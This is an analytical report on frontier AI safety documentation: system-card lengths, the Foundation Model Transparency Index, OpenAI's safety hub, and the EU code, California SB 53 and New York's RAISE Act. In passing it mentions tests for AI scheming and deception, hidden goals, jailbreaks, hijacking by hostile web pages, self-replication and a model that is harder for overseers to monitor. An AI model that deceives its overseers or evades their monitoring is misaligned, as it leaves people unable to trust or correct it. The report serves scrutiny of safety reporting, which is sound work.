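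Suppose an imaginary company, Larkspur, reports that testers got nerve-agent instructions from its chatbot in one attempt out of 100. Larkspur could make the report longer by adding twenty pages of sample conversations, or cover another risk by adding a paragraph on election fraud. It could describe its method in more detail by explaining who the testers were, how long they had and which version they attacked. But readers can check the release decision only if Larkspur also states the highest success rate it would have accepted, and why. A 200-page report could still leave out this information, even though all of it would fit in two pages.

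These measures disagree about whether OpenAI's reports got thinner between GPT-4 and o3.

| Measure | GPT-4 card, March 2023 | o3 and o4-mini card, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 pages, 29 of them main text | About 32 pages |
| Range of risks | Twelve areas, including jobs and the race between developers | Three framework categories, deception, and seven pages of more ordinary safety tests |
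| Detail of method | Few numbers on weapons or hacking | Scores on many tests, often beside human or earlier-model results |
| Checking the decision | A "safety critical threshold" that OpenAI never defined | A verdict on whether each model reached the High level |

The o3 card is about half as long as the GPT-4 card but has far more measurements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, listed four biology tests, 100 hacking puzzles at three levels of difficulty, two simulated network attacks, and five tests of AI research skills in the o3 card. The GPT-4 card is longer only if you count more than its main text, which is slightly shorter than the o3 card.

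The older card was better in some respects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found the o3 card much sparser on how OpenAI enforced its usage policies. A critic could fairly call it thinner on this subject but still prefer its weapons tests.

### Counting pages

In July 2025, the Institute compared seven developers' documents. It counted the pages on severe risks, such as weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and rated the detail in four areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, and scheming (a model deceiving its overseers). The table gives its figures for five developers and adds two of Anthropic's 2026 cards, with page counts from the originals.

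| Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks | Share | Areas with a "high" rating for detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 122 | 36 | 30% | 4 of 4 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 51% | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 47% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 | 7% | None |
| Grok 3 | No card | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 317 | 54 | 17% | Not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 | 45 | 21% | Not rated |

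Small differences in these counts mean little. The Llama 4 card is a web page, so the Institute counted a browser printout, which might have been longer or shorter with other settings. The Claude 4 and o3 cards each cover two models. The count for Google includes its deception tests, while the count for Anthropic leaves out a 29-page assessment of whether Claude had hidden goals or deceived people. None of this changes the gap between Meta's one page and the other companies' 8 to 36 pages.

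Google had half as many pages on severe risks as OpenAI, but the Institute rated its detail higher on hacking and AI research, the two technical areas other than biology. One reason is that Google had published several of its tests separately, including a 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness, so it didn't have to explain everything in the card. The ratings are an advocacy group's judgement, but anyone can repeat the page counts, and the two are more useful together. OpenAI had five pages on outside evaluators' tests, compared with two for Anthropic and half a page for Google.

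Total length can be especially misleading. DeepSeek's R1 technical report was 22 pages long, longer than Google's card, but it contained no safety evaluations.

The 2026 cards show that a document can grow without adding much on severe risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 2.6 times as long as the Claude 4 card but has only 1.5 times as many pages on severe risks. It has 54 pages on these risks, 119 on alignment, 56 on general capabilities and 34 on the model's possible welfare. The 54 pages are a conservative count because some of the alignment chapter also bears on severe risks.

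Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 was a third shorter. The alignment chapter accounts for 70 of the 105 missing pages. In June, that chapter had a 14-page section on whether the model recognised tests, and separate sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs. The September table of contents has none of these headings, though it has new ones on possible blind spots in Anthropic's automated audit and on the model's computer-use training. The later card therefore seems thinner on some subjects and richer on others. The severe-risk pages fell by much less, from 54 to 45.

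Long cards also take a long time to read. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some developers reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and companies using the same benchmark often ran it under different conditions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card by a regular reviewer of these documents, skips whatever had not changed much since earlier models.

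For 16 days, that card's executive summary mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed chapter gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Before the correction, someone who read only the summary would have got the wrong risk level, even with 317 pages of evidence available.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

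People who think the whole industry became less open often cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score rose sharply in 2024 and then fell by almost as much.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents | The original 100 |
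| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies wrote reports for the index | The same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers prepared the other six | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged |

The 2024 rise came largely from the new way of gathering information. Companies could include information in their reports that they had never made public, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. This made the companies more open, but they disclosed the information in answer to the researchers' questions, so the rise doesn't show that system cards had improved.

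In 2025, the researchers made many of the questions harder. For example, a company could previously get a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. It now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

Bommasani and colleagues report that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2025, reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers prepared. This is probably partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part, but companies can also supply facts that no outsider could find. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the drop in their scores may be partly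 due to this change.

### Where the 17-point fall came from

Nine companies had scores in both 2024 and 2025, so a reader can estimate how much of the fall came from the change in which companies were scored.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
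| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Wan and colleagues list six of the declines in a footnote: 2, 5, 6, 14, 29 and 37 points. These total 93 points, an average fall of 15.5. That average does not confirm the headline figure, despite the apparent match, because it leaves out IBM and Writer, which gained 47 points between them, and AI21 Labs, which lost less than 10.

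average fall = (93 − 47 + AI21's loss) ÷ 9 = between 5.2 and 6.1 points

The same nine companies therefore account for only about a third of the 17-point drop. About half came from adding four companies with low scores, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14), which pulled the 2025 average down from 49 to 41. The remaining three points or so came from the departure of five companies that scored above average in 2024.

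Even a fall of five or six points doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy, because the questions also changed. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model, which people could download, in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. The company had changed how it released its flagship model as well as what it wrote about it.

The most controlled comparison would use the same companies and the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues looked for examples of change in these indicators but did not publish an average for them. Across the wider set of questions, they found clear cases where companies had stopped disclosing information. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that Microsoft Azure had supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. Meta had previously given the number of chips it used for training, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and the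 total hours.

They also found that companies' answers had become wordier, partly because companies now explained why they wouldn't disclose something. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Giving a reason for a refusal is more honest than silence, but it makes a document longer without disclosing the information.

### What the index has to do with severe risks

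Most of the index covers subjects other than a model's risks and their mitigation. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover how a company builds its model, including its data and computing power, and 36 cover how people use the model and how the company oversees that use. The other 30 cover the model and its release. Only five of those are under "Risks" and five under "Model Mitigations", and one more covers thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company could score 89 without disclosing anything on those 11 indicators.

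IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Its report gives safety scores for a small version of its Granite model on seven harms, including explicit content, discrimination and the leaking of personal information. None of the seven is specifically about weapons or a model escaping human control. That may be reasonable for a small model, but IBM's higher index score doesn't mean that it reported on catastrophic risks better than Anthropic, which scored 46.

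The fall in OpenAI's score to 35 is also poor evidence that its risk reporting got worse. OpenAI earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for mitigations, the same as Anthropic. It earned none for computing power, data properties or basic information about the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 documents had the same imbalance.

A safety reader can learn more about the detail of a company's methods and its release decision from some individual indicators than from the total score. Only IBM published the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk tests. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) got the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release. Each indicator is scored yes or no, however, so it can't show whether a test was any good.

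### The study of 100 model cards

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. More than 90% had sections on architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% had a section on safety evaluation and about 60% had one on bias and fairness, though many of these sections were superficial. This difference may not mean that developers neglect safety in favour of technical detail.

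This is useful evidence about the many models that people download from the site, but not about OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents, which have the opposite pattern, with plenty on safety and very little on architecture or computing power. The study also covered the cards at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they had become thinner.

In a separate study, Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge whether the documentation for 50 models, including some from frontier developers, omitted each topic, mentioned it or covered it in detail. Safety tests and critical risks account for 45% of the total score. Deception had the largest gap, with the 50 models together losing 148 of a possible 200 points.

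On this scale, xAI was among the leaders with about 80%, but the Transparency Index ranked it joint last with 14 out of 100. The two studies assessed different xAI models and gave credit for different kinds of information, so both results could be fair. Anyone who quotes a single transparency score for xAI should therefore explain what it measures.

### What changed at each developer

Meta has the clearest decline. It published two uplift studies for Llama 3, but for Llama 4 the Future of Life Institute found minimal detail on weapons and hacking, no quantitative results, and nothing on automated AI research or scheming. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, which Stanford University (2025) connects with the company's lower score in the index. Meta lost points in all three parts of the index, so the drop reflects more than reduced disclosure about data and computing power. It had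 resumed publishing cards by August 2026, when it released two of its Muse models.

Google published more about severe risks, but did so late. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card eventually had eight pages on these risks, including scores, which the Gemini 1.0 reports had not given. Google's index score was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, and it earned only one of the five points for risks. The index required developers to publish at release and name their outside testers, so Google lost points on both counts, even where its tests were fairly detailed.

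**OpenAI** became more informative about dangerous capabilities and less so about its own operations. Length is a particularly poor guide to how informative its updates are. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, refers readers to two earlier cards for most of its approach to safeguards, so a page count would miss much of what applies to the model. Later cards can be long. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 28,000 words, according to the companion site to the study by Campsie and colleagues. The card also discloses an unwelcome result, which is better evidence of substance than its word count: Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers have a harder time detecting misbehaviour.

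Anthropic published a biology post without scores in 2023, then reported more than ten biological and chemical tests for Claude 4. Its September 2026 card is shorter, but still gives readers enough information to argue that Anthropic should have been more cautious about one result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets.

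**xAI** moved in the opposite direction from Meta. It published fairly brief cards for the first few models after Grok 3. Campsie and colleagues consider the Grok 4.6 card, released in August 2026, to be xAI's first extensive one. xAI's reports can't have become thinner in 2025, because there was no Grok 3 card to compare them with.

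## Whether 2025 was a decline or a move to other documents

Meta published less about severe risks in 2025, Anthropic published more, and OpenAI reported more about weapons but less about the company itself. Critics who look at the late and missing system cards conclude that safety reporting declined. Developers may instead have moved the information into documents that readers looking only for system cards would miss.

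### The argument for decline

The case for a decline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers used to publish a full safety report with each major model.
2. In 2025, they released several major models without one.
3. They published nothing equivalent in its place.
4. Safety documentation therefore declined.

Transformer made a similar argument soon after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, so it might have been more dangerous, and without a model card nobody outside Google could tell. Wan and colleagues made a broader claim, based on their transparency index, that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated".

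The premise about the past is the weakest. It fits GPT-4 but not Gemini Pro, which Google launched in 2023 without any dangerous-capability results, or GPT-4o, whose system card came out 87 days after the model. Still, the leading developers usually published some safety information at launch before 2025.

Of the ten well-known 2025 releases listed earlier, two had no card and three more had a late one. Grok 3 is a poor example of decline, though, because xAI had no earlier record of good reporting.

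Developers replaced the missing reports for some models but not for others. Google eventually published both a card and a technical report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI published a few test results for GPT-4.1, and xAI had still published nothing for Grok three months later. So developers published reports less promptly in early 2025, but this doesn't show that they published less over the whole year. In May, Anthropic released a long card for Claude 4 and a separate safeguards report.

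The evidence of decline is better on subjects other than weapons and hacking. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data.

| Models released in | Bias | Environmental costs | Average of seven subjects |
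|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2022 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July to September 2023 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July to September 2024 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| April to June 2025 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Each quarter includes different models (only four in the first row), so a single low score could reflect which companies released something that quarter. But Reuel and colleagues also compared each company's reporting with its own earlier reporting. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. They saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

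The scores for environmental costs fell early and stayed low, while those for bias recovered in the summer of 2025. One developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything" about the environment. Another said the political climate had led them to downplay bias. These are only two of ten interviews, but they suggest some omissions were deliberate.

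### The argument for relocation

The case for relocation has the same form:

1. Developers moved safety material from system cards into framework reports, web pages of test results, research papers and outsiders' reports.
2. These documents are public and timely.
3. They cover the same models.
4. The total amount of safety information therefore did not fall.

Nobody seems to argue explicitly for the full view that safety documentation moved to other documents in 2025 rather than declined. OpenAI comes closest, because it presents the system card as one channel among several. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists system cards under "Transparency" alongside academic publications, enforcement reports, threat reports and the Safety Evaluations Hub, a page of test results launched on 14 May 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* described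 the hub as a sign that the company was "stepping up its transparency efforts" after criticism over GPT-4.1.

According to OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a system card describes safety at launch, while the hub lets the company share results "on an ongoing basis". At launch it covered four kinds of text-based test:

- whether a model refuses forbidden requests, and whether it also refuses harmless ones
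- whether it resists jailbreaks, both from the academic literature and from human testers
- how often it gives false answers to factual questions
- whether it puts OpenAI's instructions above those of app developers and users when they conflict

On OpenAI's hub, readers can choose a test and compare several models on it without opening a separate card for each. The hub included models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*.

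But most of this material was still in the system cards. OpenAI says on its hub that the same tests appear in its system cards, and that the hub contains only a subset of its safety results. Anthropic's Transparency Hub similarly summarises its cards. Its summary of the Claude 4 card (Anthropic, 2025) includes a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon. People scored 63% with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, and 25% with only basic internet resources. Anthropic refers readers to the card for its complete published results.

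Some documents mainly repeat others, so using the number of documents to show that total documentation did not decline would mean counting the same tests two or three times. For example, OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* contains what appear to be OpenAI's answers, which describe the red teaming of GPT-4o and then link to the GPT-4o system card.

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of safety results moving to another document. Thirty days after OpenAI released the model to developers, OpenAI's *Model release notes* directed readers to the hub for its detailed safety results, but the hub had no tests on weapons, hacking or self-improvement. GPT-4.1 also had no system card, although OpenAI advised readers to consult the system card alongside the hub for a more complete picture.

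The claim that the other documents are public also needs qualifying, because OpenAI's safeguards reports are internal and can't count towards the public total.

Coverage of different versions of the same model is also inconsistent. OpenAI did not write a card for o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, saying that both use the same underlying model. Two months later, it ran separate biology tests on the equivalent version of GPT-5 because extra computation during use can improve some scores. The caution made more sense for GPT-5, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, but it still shows that two versions can need separate tests even when they share an underlying model.

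Outsiders can't fill every gap. Reuel and colleagues gave outside evaluations an average score of 2.64 for detail, against 0.77 for developers' own reports. Part of that difference arises because they searched for outside studies by subject, such as bias, so those studies were bound to discuss it, while a developer's report got a zero for each subject it skipped. More importantly, they found that some facts are available only from the developer. A university can test a model for bias, but it can't work out how much electricity the training used or what the data labellers earned unless the company discloses it.

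### Tracing GPT-4's risk areas to GPT-5

One way to test whether the material moved to other documents is to look for each of the GPT-4 card's twelve risk areas in the documents for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The table covers OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the hub as it stood in May 2025, and the outside reports that OpenAI cites. "Briefly" means a score or two with little discussion.

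| Risk area in 2023 | Where it appears for GPT-5 | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | Card; the hub has this kind of test | A 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 |
| Harmful content | Card; the hub has this kind of test | Tests of forbidden requests and jailbreaks; 25 security specialists compared GPT-5 and o3 on planning violent attacks |
| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Card, briefly | One bias test and exam scores in 13 languages |
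| Disinformation and influence operations | Card, briefly | One jailbreak score for abuse, disinformation and hate combined; no score for persuasion |
| Weapons proliferation | Card; threat model in the ChatGPT agent card | Five biology tests by OpenAI, and more by the nonprofit SecureBio; very little on nuclear weapons |
| Privacy | Card, briefly | Scores on requests involving personal data |
| Cybersecurity | Card | Hacking puzzles, five simulated networks, and an outside test in which GPT-5 solved none of four hard challenges |
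| Risky emergent behaviours | Card; METR's own report | Deception rates, Apollo's tests, and METR's view that the model was unlikely to be able to replicate itself |
| Interactions with other systems | Card, in a new form | Tests of whether hostile web pages and tools can hijack the model |
| Economic impacts | Not in the card or on the hub | Paid programming tasks, but only as a test of AI self-improvement |
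| Acceleration | Not in the card or on the hub | Tests of whether GPT-5 speeds up AI research, but nothing on how its launch affects the race between companies |
| Overreliance | Card, in part | A test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but no measure of how far people trust wrong answers |

The GPT-5 card still covers ten of the twelve areas, so little moved to other documents. The main exceptions are METR's full reasoning and OpenAI's account of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. The two areas missing from the card, economic impacts and acceleration, weren't on the hub either. Even if OpenAI had added every GPT-5 score to the hub, the tests it had in May could have covered only two of the twelve areas.

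The GPT-5 card also provides some evidence against a decline. OpenAI used more than 400 outside testers for GPT-5, compared with just over 50 for GPT-4, and it measured many things that it had only described in 2023. Influence operations are the main exception. In 2023, OpenAI discussed how GPT-4 compared with human propagandists, but by the time of GPT-5 it had stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. Its threat reports may show who has misused its products, but they don't measure how persuasive a new model is.

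The table records where a subject appears, not how good the tests were. Its headings date from 2023, so it leaves out newer subjects that OpenAI now covers, such as health advice. It also doesn't include all of OpenAI's research papers, so a subject marked "Not in the card or on the hub" may still appear elsewhere. For example, OpenAI may well have published something about GPT-5 and jobs in one of those papers.

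The choice of model affects the result more than any of these limits. GPT-5 is close to a best case for OpenAI because it was a flagship model and its system card came out on time. The same exercise for GPT-4.1 would show two areas covered on the hub, hallucinations and harmful content, and no card to cover the other ten. A critic and a defender of OpenAI could reach opposite conclusions about the same year by choosing different models.

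### What scattered reporting costs readers

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary company, publishes a hacking score for version 2 of its model in June and a jailbreak score for version 2.1 in August. In September, an outside group reports on an early version that the public never used. All three results could be accurate without showing whether the model on sale in September is both good at hacking and easy to jailbreak. That combination makes a model dangerous, and a reader can establish it only from tests of the same version.

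OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company gives outside groups early checkpoints, and sometimes versions with fewer safeguards. For example, SecureBio tested a GPT-5 version from 13 July and a less restricted one from 26 July.

Two documents can report different results for the same model because the tests used different settings. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 reported 74.9% on a programming test, while the GPT-5 card's results for that test come from a more verbose setting that customers couldn't select. ChatGPT agent failed one simulated hacking exercise in all 16 attempts reported in its own card, but succeeded in one of the 30 reported in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI explains both differences in the GPT-5 card, but someone who read only the launch post or the ChatGPT agent card wouldn't know about them.

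Google spread its safety case for Gemini 3 Pro over a model card, a framework report and a supplement on methods. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) writes that such a set is "not inherently weaker than a single long report" and may even be clearer if readers have a stable way to navigate it. But when people share only the short model card, readers learn that the model reached none of Google's danger levels without learning how Google defined those levels or tested for them.

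Web pages add another problem, because a company can change them after people have read and cited them. The GPT-5 card is still dated 7 August 2025, but OpenAI added a section on 24 April 2026 about how easily overseers can monitor the model's reasoning. The addition is useful and labelled, but a researcher who wants to know what the public could read at launch has to notice the label and leave that section out.

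Other edits are harder to spot. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, could detect two of them only because it keeps dated copies, which most readers don't. On 5 September 2026, its *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) recorded that OpenAI had moved several system cards on its safety page behind a "Load more" button and had edited the links and references on the GPT-5 card page. ConductAtlas rated both changes as minor, and the cards were still available.

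Google DeepMind has moved its model cards to a new web address and lists no dates for the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 cards. Seven Gemma model cards are all dated 25 February 2025, probably because of a bulk update.

The hub is especially prone to this problem because OpenAI plans to replace its tests once most models do well on them. In the GPT-5 card, the company said it would soon stop publishing its older set of forbidden requests for that reason. A test that every model passes is little use for comparing new models, but if OpenAI also removes the old results, readers lose the only scores that let them compare a new model with one from two years earlier.

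OpenAI has since put its cards and addenda on one site, which reduces the scattering, but readers still have to combine information from separate documents. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI listed two separate October updates that covered GPT-6 Luna, in addition to the model's original card.

### Divergence

Another reading is that the industry had no single direction in 2025, because some developers reported much more and others much less. Wan and colleagues come close to this view. They found such large differences between companies that they attribute transparency mainly to how much each company cares about it rather than to industry-wide pressures. Of the six companies in all three editions of their index, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

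Any group of companies will change by different amounts, so a claim that they diverged is useful only if the gap between them grew. Among the nine companies that Wan and colleagues scored in both 2024 and 2025, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from at most 34 points to 77. Harder questions and missing company reports may explain part of that increase, but probably not all of it.

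However, IBM and Mistral are at the two ends of that range, and neither is a company people usually have in mind when they worry about frontier models. Among the five of the nine companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), the gap in general transparency shrank slightly, from 19 points to 15.

The companies differed much more in what they reported about severe risks. In the spring of 2025, Meta had about one page on these risks and Anthropic had 36, while xAI had no card for Grok 3. A reader's view of the industry therefore depends heavily on which company's model they looked at. These differences in reporting are the strongest evidence for divergence, and they concern the risks that matter most in these documents.

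The gap may also have been temporary. Samadi, writing in June 2026, describes Meta's safety report for a later model, Muse Spark, as the most expansive single document of the eight in the study. Meta reported that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, then argued that the safeguards made it acceptable to release. Meta's reporting had gone from one page to a full safety argument in about a year.

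The best of the three readings also depends on the subject. Decline fits the reporting on environmental costs well. Relocation fits part of the evidence on autonomy, since the GPT-5 card includes a summary by METR, which published its full reasoning separately. Divergence between developers fits weapons and hacking best, because Anthropic and OpenAI reported far more than they had in 2023, while Meta reported less than it had for Llama 3.

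### What would settle the question

A proper test would start with a fixed list of facts that a safety report ought to contain, such as the score on a biology test, the version tested and the result that would have stopped the release. Researchers would then look for each fact in every public document about a model, for the same companies each year. The three readings predict different results:

| Reading | Facts in system cards | Facts in all public documents | Gap between companies |
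|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Fall | Fall at most companies | Little change |
| Relocation | Fall | Stay level | Little change |
| Divergence | Rise at some companies, fall at others | Rise at some companies, fall at others | Grows |

Reuel and colleagues came close to running this test for social impacts. They searched developers' technical reports, blogs and press releases as well as their cards, so a fact that had moved from a card to a blog post would still have counted. They still found declines, which is good evidence that developers reported less about bias and environmental impact rather than moving the information elsewhere. They left out evaluations by METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute because these cover other subjects, and nobody seems to have done an equivalent study of severe risks.

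Such a study would need dated copies of web pages, because the current version of a model card may contain facts that weren't there at launch. It would also need a deadline for counting a fact as missing, and the choice of deadline could change the answer. Google published its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 45 days after the first public release, so they would count as missing after 30 days and present after 90. Researchers should probably count at both 30 and 90 days. If most of the facts missing at 30 days appeared by day 90, the main problem in 2025 was delay, and if they never appeared, the critics were right that the public lost information.

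## Reports required by law and the move toward common formats

In 2025, lawmakers began to specify what a safety report must contain. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July, California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that had published safety reports voluntarily or because they had pledged to must now produce at least some of this information.

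### How the practice became a duty

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 is much narrower and takes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

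*California SB 53* (2025) builds on what companies were already doing. The California Legislature credits the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but finds that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. It concludes that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

New York's lawmakers passed their own bill in June 2025, three months before California's law. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the changes replaced much of the bill's text with California's. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to *Trust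 but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duty, and the code is an optional way to meet it. Companies can show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

The rules also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

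The state laws put most of their duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a smaller developer of a frontier model must publish a basic report, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### What the reports must contain

The EU code requires by far the most. A company that signs it must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report includes:

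- a general description of the model's architecture, training method and data, along with its system prompt and the principles it should follow
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail
- all test results that bear on those risks, how staff ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
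- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Companies had kept several of these items from the public, such as OpenAI's safety threshold for GPT-4 and the margin in Anthropic's Claude 3 tests. A company that followed the code would have to give the AI Office both kinds of information for a new model. The office can also ask for a detailed description of the architecture, which OpenAI has withheld from the public since GPT-4.

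The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Including manipulation is notable because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework three months before the code came out.

SB 53 sets two levels of disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Some of this resembles the model card proposed in 2018, but without the test results that were the main purpose of that proposal. A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The law doesn't specify how detailed these summaries must be.

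The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these summaries further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control. The definition excludes bias and environmental harm, the subjects on which the evidence of declining disclosure was strongest. The EU code is a little broader because companies must at least consider discrimination and environmental harm when they list their risks.

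The California and New York laws require the same transparency reports, but their framework requirements differ. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe its framework "in detail", a phrase missing from the California law. New York's regulator could use it to reject a vague framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* incorrectly describes the frameworks as identical too.

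| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required contents | Full test results and methods, safeguards, outside reports, and the argument for accepting the risk | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The same as California |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them | The public; summaries about internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; summaries about internal use go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
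| What the public sees | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | The transparency report, with any redactions described and justified | The same as California |

The timing rules are:

- **EU code:** the AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts the company's good faith and already has an interim report.
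- **SB 53:** the company publishes its report before or at the same time as it deploys the model.
- **RAISE Act:** the rule is the same as California's.

### How the rules would have treated the cases of 2025

California's SB 53 settles some of the arguments about late reports by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its computing threshold, Google would probably have had to publish a report for the "experimental" version immediately. Google might have relied on an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that argument would have been weak for a product in a consumer app.

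The legal test is the amount of computing power used to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the duty to report just by saying that a model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But a new version of an existing model needs a report only if the company has "substantially modified" it, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that. A developer could therefore set its criteria so that few updates need a report.

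In Europe, the public could still have received nothing about a model like GPT-4.1. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the code's conditions. An older model can meet part of those conditions by having gone on the market before the code came out, even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The code also sets no deadline for publishing a summary, so a signatory could deliver its full report to the AI Office on launch day and publish the summary weeks later.

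### Reports that only regulators see

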